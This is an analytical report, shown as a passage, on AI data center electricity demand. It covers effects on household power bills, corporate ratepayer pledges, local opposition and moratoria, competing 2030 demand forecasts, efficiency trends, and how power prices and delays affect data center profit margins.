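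Other studies point to small increases. A Georgia Tech study found that retail rates rose slightly on average after a county's first data center opened, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). Ryu and Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that a location's first data center added $2.30 per megawatt-hour (0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour) to the local cost of congested lines in its first year, according to a summary by the National Center for Energy Analytics.

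Much of the disagreement arises because EPRI's data end in 2024, while PJM's customers didn't start paying the first of the high auction prices until June 2025. The effect on rates also varies by location. E3 notes that a recent Berkeley study also linked growing demand to lower rates, except in PJM, where spare capacity has run out. In addition, EPRI used the full retail price, which includes local wires and many other costs, while the monitor's main figures cover only capacity.

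The evidence is reasonably consistent with data centers slightly lowering average bills while grids had spare capacity, then beginning to raise them in PJM once that capacity ran out. It is unclear whether these increases will spread to other regions. National retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, and Storrow (2026) suggests in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that the year may mark a turning point. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the AI build-out to raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028.

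### What companies have promised

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the American Public Power Association, they promised to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers, to pay for all the grid upgrades they require, and to pay whether or not they use the power. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) describes this as a guarantee that data centers "will not increase household electricity costs".

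The pledge is nonbinding, and utilities and regulators would have to turn it into rates and contracts, according to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*. Microsoft separately said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and cover price increases they cause. These promises are binding only if the companies write them into contracts.

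Even a company that keeps its word may raise other people's bills for a while. Power plants take much longer to build than data centers, so a new data center in PJM could draw on existing supply for two years or more. Bowring told Utility Dive that companies can't meet the pledge under PJM's current rules, because their demand raises the auction price for everyone. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, or else buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

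Utility tariffs, the price schedules that state regulators approve, are enforceable, and many new ones require large customers to make minimum payments. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff under which new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for unused lines. It does little about capacity prices, since AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants. Minimum payments also end when the contract does. In the earlier example of a $2 billion plant, a 12-year contract would leave 60% of the cost unrecovered.

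In March 2026, South Dakota's governor signed two laws that impose new, enforceable infrastructure requirements on large data centers, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, as "blocked or delayed" between January and March 2026. News reports often say that local opposition stopped all of them, but some were only delayed.

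Data Center Watch set out its definitions in an earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. A project is blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It is delayed if opposition has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. A similar proposal nearby counts as a new project, so the original still counts as blocked even if the developer moves only a short distance.

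This affects the totals a lot. The earlier report counted $18 billion of blocked projects, but $14 billion of that was a single Arizona proposal by the developer Tract, which withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later. The delayed projects included one in Fort Worth whose zoning the city council had already approved.

Outright cancellations are fewer. Fortune (2026) put them at six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Axios reported that a separate database kept by the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancellations in February. Delayed projects can still end up abandoned. Data Center Watch listed the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia as delayed in March 2025. The developer QTS abandoned its plans there in July 2026 after years of lawsuits, according to S&P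 Global.

Opposition is also seldom the only cause. Data Center Watch itself cautions that grid access, regulation and market conditions affect these projects too. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developer of a 250 MW data center in North Carolina blamed zoning changes when it withdrew, but that residents had also protested about water, air quality and costs.

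The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833, then rose only slightly, to 843.

### Moratoria and lawsuits

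On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centers, for up to a year. S&P Global reports that lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

Local governments have moved faster, sometimes before anyone has proposed a data center. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, citing its water supply. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports both examples and describes most such pauses as time to write rules on land use, noise, water and electricity. A pause can end in approval with conditions, so the number of moratoria is a poor guide to how much construction they will prevent.

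Developers have started to challenge local decisions and won some disputes, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. In the best-known case, officials in Saline Township, Michigan, refused zoning for a large data center in 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled. Construction then went ahead on the project, now valued at $16 billion. Small towns can rarely afford a long lawsuit against a company of that size. Opponents are hiring lawyers too, and Miquel Vila, who leads the research at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that more of these fights may end up in court.

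### Electricity bills in the 2026 elections

Some local politicians had already lost their seats over data centers. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member on the ballot who had supported an Amazon data center. By September 2026, 17 ballot measures related to data centers had advanced across the country, but Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections.

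The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026) reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills blamed on data centers before the November 2026 midterms. Transformer (November 2026), a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The national result therefore can't be treated as a vote on data centers, even though bills were a prominent campaign issue.

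### Public consent as part of power security

Power security includes knowing when the electricity will arrive, and a developer can't know that if a county or state may halt its project. The pause that Governor Abbott ordered held up new grid connections in Texas, which had welcomed data centers. Building on-site generation doesn't avoid the problem, because Data Center Watch finds that projects with their own power plants tend to attract additional opposition. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that growing opposition could weaken the credit quality of data center projects, Utility Dive reported.

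AI companies could afford to pay more for consent. By the estimate above, data centers will add $4.8 billion to other customers' capacity charges in 2027/28, or about $56 million for each 200 MW of data center demand. SemiAnalysis estimates that a six-month delay at a 200 MW site would cost a company $1 billion or more in revenue, so repaying its share of the charges would cost little by comparison.

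However, one company's payment wouldn't lower bills much if other companies on the same grid paid nothing, which is an argument for tariffs and auction rules that apply to all of them. Money for electricity bills also wouldn't address residents' objections to noise, water use or secret negotiations.

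## How much electricity AI will need by 2030

If AI needs much less electricity than forecasters expect, the shortage Gartner predicts may never happen, and utility customers could end up paying for unneeded power plants. Forecasts for 2030 differ widely because forecasters count different things and disagree about how long technology companies will keep raising their spending on AI.

### Gartner's record

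Between November 2024 and June 2026, Gartner lowered its 2027 forecast for AI-optimized servers from 500 TWh to 258. That looks like a cut of almost half, but Gartner was probably not counting the same thing both times. ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators* gives more of the 2024 series:

| AI-optimized servers (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Increase, 2025–2027 |
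|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of November 2024 | 335 | 401 | 500 | 165 |
| Forecast of June 2026 | 95 | 175 | 258 | 163 |
| Difference | 240 | 226 | 242 | 2 |

The gap between the two forecasts stays near 240 TWh, and the increase Gartner expected between 2025 and 2027 is almost identical in both. If Gartner had simply overestimated growth in 2024, the gap would widen every year.

Cooling explains only part of the gap. Gartner said data centers would require the 500 TWh "to run incremental AI-optimized servers", which could include cooling. But adding a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure to the 2026 series gives only 147 TWh for 2025 and 395 TWh for 2027.

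The 2024 series also starts implausibly high, at 195 TWh in 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) estimates that the world's data centers drew an average of about 41 GW that year, or 360 TWh, and that AI used about 8% of it. Gartner's figure would put AI's share at more than half. Either the 2024 series covered much more than AI servers or its starting point was badly wrong. Either way, the drop from 500 to 258 TWh is poor evidence that demand for AI disappointed, or that a lack of power held it down.

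Gartner forecasts that all data centers will use 565 TWh in 2026, but only 175 TWh of that is for AI servers. The total exceeds the 500 TWh, but this doesn't mean that demand is ahead of schedule.

Gartner's totals are easier to compare because its last two forecasts start from almost the same consumption in 2025. In November 2025, Gartner expected data centers to use 980 TWh in 2030. In June 2026, it expected over 1,200 TWh, which raises the forecast growth between 2025 and 2030 by at least 40%. Most of the increase is for AI servers. Gartner had expected them to use 432 TWh in 2030, and Tom's Hardware reports that they make up close to half of the new total, or nearly 600 TWh. In its June release, Gartner gave no reason for the change.

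### The prediction that power would constrain 40% of AI data centers

Gartner also predicted in 2024 that a lack of power would leave 40% of existing AI data centers "operationally constrained" by 2027. It did not define the term. Read strictly, it could mean data centers that lack the electricity to run all their servers. Read more loosely, it could also include any site whose owner wants to expand but can't get a bigger power connection. Gartner also did not say whether the 40% refers to sites or capacity, which matters because a few huge campuses hold much of the world's AI hardware.

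Gartner gave no count of constrained data centers in either of its later forecasts. The best-documented case elsewhere is xAI's first Memphis site, and one site can't establish a percentage. Most other evidence is about data centers that haven't been built yet. TechRadar, for example, wrote that nearly half of all data centers in 2026 had been delayed or cancelled, and blamed public opposition and hardware shortages as well as power. That fits Gartner's companion prediction, that shortages would limit the growth of new data centers from 2026, much better than the 40% figure.

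The strict version of the claim is probably false, because chips cost so much more than electricity that few owners would install chips they couldn't power. The loose version may well be true, but it would be true of almost any growing company.

### Shipments, chips and lists of projects

Forecasters use three main methods, each with its own blind spot.

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley start from planned shipments of computing equipment. They multiply the number of devices by the electricity each one uses in a year, then add simulated electricity use for cooling in different types of buildings and locations. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reported the latest update in June. The update's central forecast for data centers in 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of American electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The method is strongest for the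 next few years because customers have already ordered much of the equipment. By 2030, it depends more on guesses about future orders.

A second method starts from the supply of AI chips or the money to buy them. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper produced with Epoch AI, assumes that AI had about 10 GW of capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. The computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the computing done per watt improved 1.4-fold. Dividing one by the other gives growth in power of about 64% a year, and five years of that turns 10 GW into roughly 120 GW. The paper compares this with three other assumptions:

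| Assumption | AI capacity worldwide, 2030 | United States, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production grows 70% a year | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Installed computing power keeps its recent trend | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Hyperscalers' spending grows 40% a year | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Hyperscalers' spending grows 5% a year | 60 GW | 30 GW |

Chip forecasts can overstate electricity use because chips draw no power while they sit in a warehouse. For this reason, BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research business, treats its own chip-based scenario as an upper bound. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF’s new US data center capacity outlook* puts the data center capacity added worldwide between 2023 and 2033 at up to 325 GW if chip supply is the only limit, with 207 GW of it in the United States. The US figure is the most that companies could add over those ten years, although the headline of Walton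 (2026), *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, makes it sound like a forecast of total demand in 2033.

BloombergNEF's main forecast, 118 GW for the United States in 2030, relies on a list of announced projects. Unlike chip sales, the list shows where data centers will need power. But developers can announce projects much faster than they can build them. The American list grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026, which raised the forecast even though the announcements had not increased chip production.

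### Comparing the forecasts

The IEA published the most recent world forecast in November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that data centers could use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 in the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which accounts for policies governments have already put forward. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) extends to 2035.

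Anthropic, an AI developer, estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It cited two outside forecasts for AI worldwide in 2028: 117 GW from the RAND Corporation, and about 80 GW from SemiAnalysis, which excluded cooling and put 56 GW of its total in the United States. Anthropic itself expected to use a 5 GW data center to train a single model in 2028. It reasoned from this that several competing companies would together need 20 to 25 GW for training, and that running finished models would take at least as much again.

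| Source | Published | Coverage | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, via Euronews | November 2026 | World, all data centers | 2030 | about 1,000 TWh |
| Gartner | June 2026 | World, all data centers | 2030 | over 1,200 TWh (290 GW) |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | World, all data centers | 2035 | 2,354 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US, without cryptocurrency | 2030 | 649 TWh |
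| S&P Global | April 2026 | US, with cryptocurrency | 2030 | 183 GW |
| Walton, on BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US, all data centers | 2030 | 118 GW |
| EPRI | August 2025 | US, AI only | 2030 | over 50 GW |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | US, AI only | 2028 | at least 50 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | US, new data centers opening that year | 2030 | 84 GW |

Some of these differences shrink when the estimates are converted to the same unit. If American data centers use about half of their stated capacity, as Smith and colleagues estimate, S&P Global's 183 GW corresponds to about 800 TWh and BloombergNEF's 118 GW to about 520 TWh. These are near the two ends of the Berkeley range. The conversion is rough, since the companies may not define capacity in the same way.

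Other forecasts really do disagree. Anthropic puts American AI at 50 GW in 2028, while EPRI doesn't expect that level until 2030. On EPRI's 64% trend, the United States would have only about 22 GW in 2028. Anthropic was urging the government to speed up permits, so a high figure suited its argument, but it also knew its own plans better than outsiders did.

The IEA and Berkeley forecasts are also hard to reconcile. EPRI cites an IEA estimate that the United States accounts for 45% of the world's data center electricity use. If that share held, the IEA's worldwide forecast of 1,000 TWh would imply 450 TWh for the United States, 200 TWh less than Berkeley expects. Even recent consumption is uncertain. The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, while Gartner estimates 447 TWh. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose more.

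SemiAnalysis's forecast is much higher than the others. It compares its 84 GW for 2030 with yearly additions to the power supply, so the figure covers only the data centers added that year. If additions grow by the same percentage each year from 21 GW in 2026, they total about 235 GW over five years, which is more than S&P Global's forecast for every data center in the country. A running total of 84 GW would fit the other forecasts much better. The huge gap between supply and demand that SemiAnalysis shows for 2030 depends on its unusually high figure for that year's additions.

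A forecast can be low because the forecaster expects power to be scarce. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that its central outlook has stayed close to the 2025 version because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains are limiting near-term growth. These bottlenecks include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory. So the IEA's 1,000 TWh is an estimate of what data centers will be able to use, and they might use more if power were easier to get. EPRI's trends come closer to the amount AI companies would want.

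### The case that forecasts are too high

Lovins, who has argued for energy efficiency since the 1970s, makes the fullest case against the forecasts. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Many officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins sees the same pattern in AI. American grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024, while forecasts soared. He estimates that overbuilding could waste hundreds of billions of dollars.

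Part of his argument is that many proposed data centers will never be built. Developers had requested 99 GW of new connections to the main Texas grid by February 2025, more than double the year before, and the queue had nearly quintupled by August 2026. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Ny prognos* that data centers waiting for a connection in Texas, Virginia, Finland and the United Kingdom have requested more power than current peak demand there.

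Duplicate requests inflate these queues. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" the same project to neighboring jurisdictions. S&P Global reported in October 2025 that customers of the utility AEP had committed to 24 GW of new demand by 2030, 18 GW of it from data centers, and had requested another 190 GW without committing to it. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said AEP's new data center tariff was "culling duplicative or speculative requests".

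Chip supply is another check on the projections. London Economics International, a consulting firm, calculated that meeting projections for American data centers in 2030 would require 90% of the world's chips, which it called "unrealistic", Utility Dive reports. The firm did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, but other sources support the objection. EPRI assumes the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, and BloombergNEF's chip scenario puts the American share of new capacity at 64%.

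These are good reasons to distrust a utility's queue, but they apply less to the forecasts in the table. Berkeley counts equipment shipments and EPRI counts chips and spending, and a developer that applies for power in five places still buys only one set of chips. The reasons apply more to BloombergNEF's list. According to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?*, new early-stage projects were the main reason BloombergNEF raised its American forecast in December 2025.

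Lovins's evidence ends in 2024, so it doesn't include the growth in consumption in 2025. S&P Global found that the grid power supplied to American data centers rose 25% that year to 64.4 GW, above the 58 GW it had forecast in June. The IEA reports that data center electricity use rose 17% worldwide in 2025, in line with its projection, and 50% at AI-focused data centers. Its satellite tracking, which covers actual buildings rather than proposed projects, shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months.

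### Efficiency against rising use

Efficiency is the skeptics' other main argument. Lovins estimates that the technical efficiency of AI quadruples roughly every year. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek*, a blog post by John Quigley, argues that one Chinese model had already "demolished the justification" for a rapid expansion of gas power. DeepSeek, the company behind it, had matched leading models with a small fraction of the hardware, perhaps as little as 2%. (EPRI puts it at around 10% of the training compute of similar American models.)

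Quigley conceded that cheaper AI would probably increase electricity use in the long run, but expected demand to ease first. There was little sign of that. Electricity demand from American data centers exceeded S&P Global's forecast in the year DeepSeek's model came out, and the IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70%.

AI's electricity use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks, and both are changing very fast. The IEA finds that the energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If every web search were a simple AI text query, those queries would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use. But people are moving to uses that need more energy. Making a video or having an AI agent work through a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Major AI companies reported that their active users tripled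 in a year and their revenue grew fivefold.

If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centers used 50% more electricity, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. If the work had grown only eightfold, their electricity use would have fallen by a fifth. The growth in work and the fall in energy per task are both much larger than the change in electricity use, and they nearly cancel out, which is a good reason to be cautious about any forecast for 2030.

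In practice, companies decide how much power they need when they buy chips. EPRI notes that chips deliver about 40% more computing per watt each year and about 30% more per dollar, so a company with a constant hardware budget gets more computing each year from chips that draw about the same power. A company that owns expensive chips will usually cut prices to keep them busy before it switches them off.

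Reasoning and agentic tasks have made running AI models much more energy-intensive, which makes Lovins's further prediction of a shift from training to "far lighter, sporadic" use of finished models look dated. By 2025, Anthropic was reporting that many experts expected running models to need at least as much power as training them.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Price isn't the same as energy use, but the two trends are similar enough to confirm that efficiency gains have not slowed. These gains can coexist with fast growth in electricity use, since both happened over the same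 period.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. EPRI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ in early 2025, and assumes in its forecast that the training compute of the largest models will keep growing 4.2-fold a year.

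If better algorithms can replace so much computing, forecasts based on the size of training runs look too high, at least for companies that train as Anthropic does. EPRI expected the largest run to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030, and Anthropic in 2025 expected to reach 5 GW in 2028.

It matters much less for total demand, because a single training run uses relatively little electricity. Grok 3's data center had a peak capacity of about 150 MW, and xAI may have trained the model for around 120 days. That comes to at most 0.43 TWh, or about 0.1% of what the world's data centers used in 2025. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company that trains a model more cheaply may well spend the savings on more experiments.

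### How far demand would have to fall

PJM would meet its reserve target for 2028/29 if peak demand were about 7.3 GW lower than forecast. The forecast includes 13.5 GW more data center demand in that year than in 2025/26, so the shortage would disappear if slightly more than half of that increase failed to arrive on time. The Kleinman Center cites an analysis suggesting that only a third of the data center growth PJM forecasts will happen, which would more than eliminate the shortage. That analysis predates PJM's latest forecasts, but with so many duplicate requests, it is quite possible that data center growth in one region will fall far short of the forecast.

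If Gartner is right that grids will fall short when data centers worldwide use around 1,200 TWh, the shortfall would still come under the IEA's lower forecast, only later. At the IEA's growth rate, data centers would pass 1,200 TWh about 15 months after reaching 1,000 TWh.

A longer reprieve would probably require companies to cut their spending. Slower spending growth wouldn't be enough, since American AI capacity still grows sixfold by 2030 in EPRI's scenario where spending rises only 5% a year, and spending in 2026 is on course to grow much faster. But the IEA warns that data center investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the build-out now depends on lenders and shareholders who could change their minds. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) also counts business fundamentals among the industry's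 serious challenges, along with energy supply and community acceptance.

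## Whether electricity decides profit margins

Lenders and shareholders will keep funding data centers only while they expect the sites to make money. Wang called power security a battleground for "protecting margins", but Gartner published no costs or revenue to support that part of the claim. Electricity can reduce a company's profits if the price is high or if the company loses income while it waits for power.

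### The price of power

A 1 GW data center that draws 80% of its capacity on average uses about 7.0 TWh a year (1 GW × 80% × 8,760 hours). That electricity costs about $420 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour and about $840 million at $120.

The chips and buildings cost far more. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. Scaling up the paper's figures for a 200 MW campus gives $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for the buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure. Suppose the computing equipment lasts four years and everything else lasts 15. Those are the lifetimes that Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, use to compare data center costs for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The yearly cost is then:

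$28 billion ÷ 4 + $13 billion ÷ 15 = $7.9 billion

Electricity makes up about 5% of the total cost at $60 per megawatt-hour and 10% at $120, excluding interest, maintenance and staff. If the computing equipment lasts six years instead of four, the shares rise to 7% and 13%.

Estimates of the capital cost vary a lot. In October 2026, the brokerage Bernstein put it at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, depending on the chips, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Nvidia had told investors it was $50 billion to $60 billion, Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Across that range, electricity at $60 is about 3.5% to 6% of the yearly cost.

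Electricity is also a small share of the total in other calculations. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment at $8.5 billion, including interest, maintenance and taxes. Its assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of that. New Street Research, an investment research firm that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, uses higher power costs and still finds that depreciation of computing equipment costs about seven times as much as electricity. The server maker Foxconn has the highest electricity estimate, around $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That would be about an eighth of the total, assuming the same lifetimes as before.

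Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues have good support for calling power a "mostly insignificant" share of the total cost of AI computing. They also claim that AI developers earn so much per gigawatt that any power they can secure is worth billions. They estimate Anthropic's annual revenue per gigawatt in the "tens of billions of dollars", but the details are in a paid SemiAnalysis model.

Anthropic's results allow a rough check of revenue per gigawatt. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. On Latitude Media's podcast *Catalyst*, Eliahou Ontiveros said that Anthropic had about 1.5 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and wanted over 10 GW by 2027. If it is growing steadily toward that goal, it had about 2.7 GW in the middle of the quarter and was earning about $25 billion a year per gigawatt. If it had already reached 4 GW, it was earning $17 billion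 a year per gigawatt. Anthropic has to use that revenue to pay for its research, staff and rented computers.

Companies that rent out computers earn more per gigawatt on short contracts than on long ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang values a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), finds that this figure matches deals lasting three to six months, while contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half as much. The table shows how much margin an owner would lose if electricity rose from $60 to $120 and the rent stayed the same.

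| Source of the rent | Rent per GW a year | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts of three to six months | $40 billion | 1.1 points |
| Carnegie model, when a site is new | about $24 billion | 1.8 points |
| Long contracts, top of the range | just under $20 billion | 2.1 points |
| Long contracts, bottom of the range | $10 billion | 4.2 points |

A company would notice losing four percentage points of margin, but a loss that large requires both a doubling of the power price and a cheap long contract. Electricity matters more where it is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that industrial power in Britain costs about three times as much as in the United States, so doubling the price there would take away about three times as much margin.

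### The cost of waiting

Suppose a year's delay costs the owner of the same 1 GW site $5 billion in profit. Over ten years the site uses about 70 TWh, so starting a year earlier would be worth an extra $71 on every megawatt-hour:

$5 billion ÷ 70 million MWh = $71

The owner could pay $131 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 and still break even. Power from on-site engines cost less than that in the earlier example, at $70 to $110. A one-year head start is also realistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes about 18 months from approval to first operation with on-site power and 30 months if it waits for the grid.

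The $5 billion profit depends on how much the site earns and how full it is. At the costs above, the owner would need about $13.3 billion a year in rent to make it, and that rent is toward the lower end for long contracts.

| 1 GW site, $ billion a year | Rent | Chips and buildings | Electricity at $60 | Profit | Extra worth paying per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, at $13.3 billion rent | 13.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 5.0 | $71 |
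| Busy, at the lowest long-contract rent | 10.0 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | $24 |
| Half the chips never installed | 6.7 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | $59 |
| All the chips installed, half unrented | 6.7 | 7.9 | 0.2 | −1.4 | nothing |

A 25% drop in rent cuts the value of an early start by two-thirds. A building half full of chips is still worth opening early, because the owner has bought only half the chips and uses half the electricity. If the owner buys all the chips but can rent out only half of them, opening a year earlier only makes the losses start sooner. An owner who has already paid for the chips should still open, since some rent is better than none. The last row slightly understates costs, because cooling and networking equipment keeps running when chips are idle.

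*From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, reports that chip utilization in clusters with many clients is often 30% to 40%. The Carnegie and Epoch AI models both assume about 70%. Low utilization doesn't always mean low income, though, since customers may pay for chips they barely use.

The simple calculation also assumes that the year's profit is lost for good. If the delay only pushes back ten years of profits of $5 billion a year, the owner loses about $2.1 billion at a 6% discount rate, and the extra worth paying falls from $71 to about $30. The loss is larger if the chips arrive on time but there is no power to run them. A gigawatt's worth of computing equipment that lasts four years loses about $7 billion in value in a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think chips rarely sit without power today because owners usually take delivery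 at the end of construction, but they expect it to happen more often as companies commit to chip deliveries further ahead.

Their model is the best independent test of SemiAnalysis's argument. It follows a 100 MW data center for 12 years, adds an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward, and finds these losses for the United States:

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
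| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity 50% more expensive | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double the American power price to open a year sooner. Scaled up to 1 GW, the one-year loss is about $5.4 billion, close to the $5 billion in the example. (The six-month figure is more than half of the one-year figure because the model counts cash in whole years.)

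However, this result is sensitive to the site's revenue. The one-year loss is about 5.5% of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. Delaying all of a project's payments by a year at the model's 6% discount rate would reduce its value by 5.7%, so nearly all of the loss comes from postponing income. A less valuable site therefore loses less from a delay, while a doubled power price costs it about as much as before. The two losses would be equal if the site were worth 19% less. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If lower revenue reduces the value at the same rate, an 11% drop in revenue would make the two losses equal.

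Rents could easily fall that far. The model starts at $10 an hour per chip, based on what customers pay without a long commitment, and lowers the price as newer chips come out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether future declines will match past ones, and that power costs matter more when data centers are less profitable. Getting power early is very valuable while computing is scarce, but a company that signs a ten-year contract for expensive electricity is betting that the scarcity will last.

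A delay can also reduce a company's profit without reducing its margin. A site that hasn't opened brings in no revenue, but it doesn't cost much either if the owner hasn't bought the chips yet. The company earns less than it would have, but keeps about the same share of its revenue as profit. Delay lowers the margin when the costs have already started, for example when the company has idle chips, pays interest on a finished building, or has to rent computers elsewhere at a high price. Wang's phrase is therefore much more convincing about scaling than about margins.

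### Who pays when power costs more

Gartner had a different view of margins in 2024. Its analyst Bob Johnson predicted that data center operators would use their economic leverage to secure electricity and would pass the significantly higher cost on to companies that sell AI products. If he was right, expensive power threatens those companies' margins more than the operators', though in practice this depends on the contracts.

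Landlords with large tenants are usually well protected from higher electricity prices. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a law firm's guide for investors, reports that hyperscalers frequently sign triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays the building's running costs, including electricity, on top of the rent. Mid-sized tenants often have leases in which the rent covers some of the running costs and they pay separately for the electricity they use. Small tenants are more likely to pay a single all-inclusive price, so the landlord bears any increase until the lease is up for renewal.

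Including electricity in a fixed rent can be dangerous for a landlord. Large tenants commonly pay rent of $100 to $150 per kilowatt a month, or $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year for each megawatt. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $420,000. If a landlord had charged a fixed price covering both rent and electricity, and electricity rose to $120, the extra $420,000 would take 19% to 26% of its revenue. An owner of AI chips would lose a far smaller share because it earns much more from each megawatt.

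A triple-net lease doesn't protect a landlord from delay if the rent starts only when the building has power. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt at 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure. For a 1 GW site, a landlord who borrowed 75% of the $13 billion at 7% would owe about $680 million a year in interest while collecting no rent.

Hyperscalers buy much of their power directly and can fix the price with a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular producer. Without one, a hyperscaler that has rented out computers at a fixed price for five years has to absorb any increase in the cost of power, unless the rental contract lets it adjust the price. It can more easily raise prices for customers on short contracts, especially while computing capacity is scarce.

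Many utilities require minimum payments, which can raise the effective price of power. If a data center's owner had to pay for all the power it reserved at $60 per megawatt-hour but used only half, it would in effect pay $120 for each megawatt-hour it used. That might be worth it to open a year earlier, but securing power can also hurt margins.

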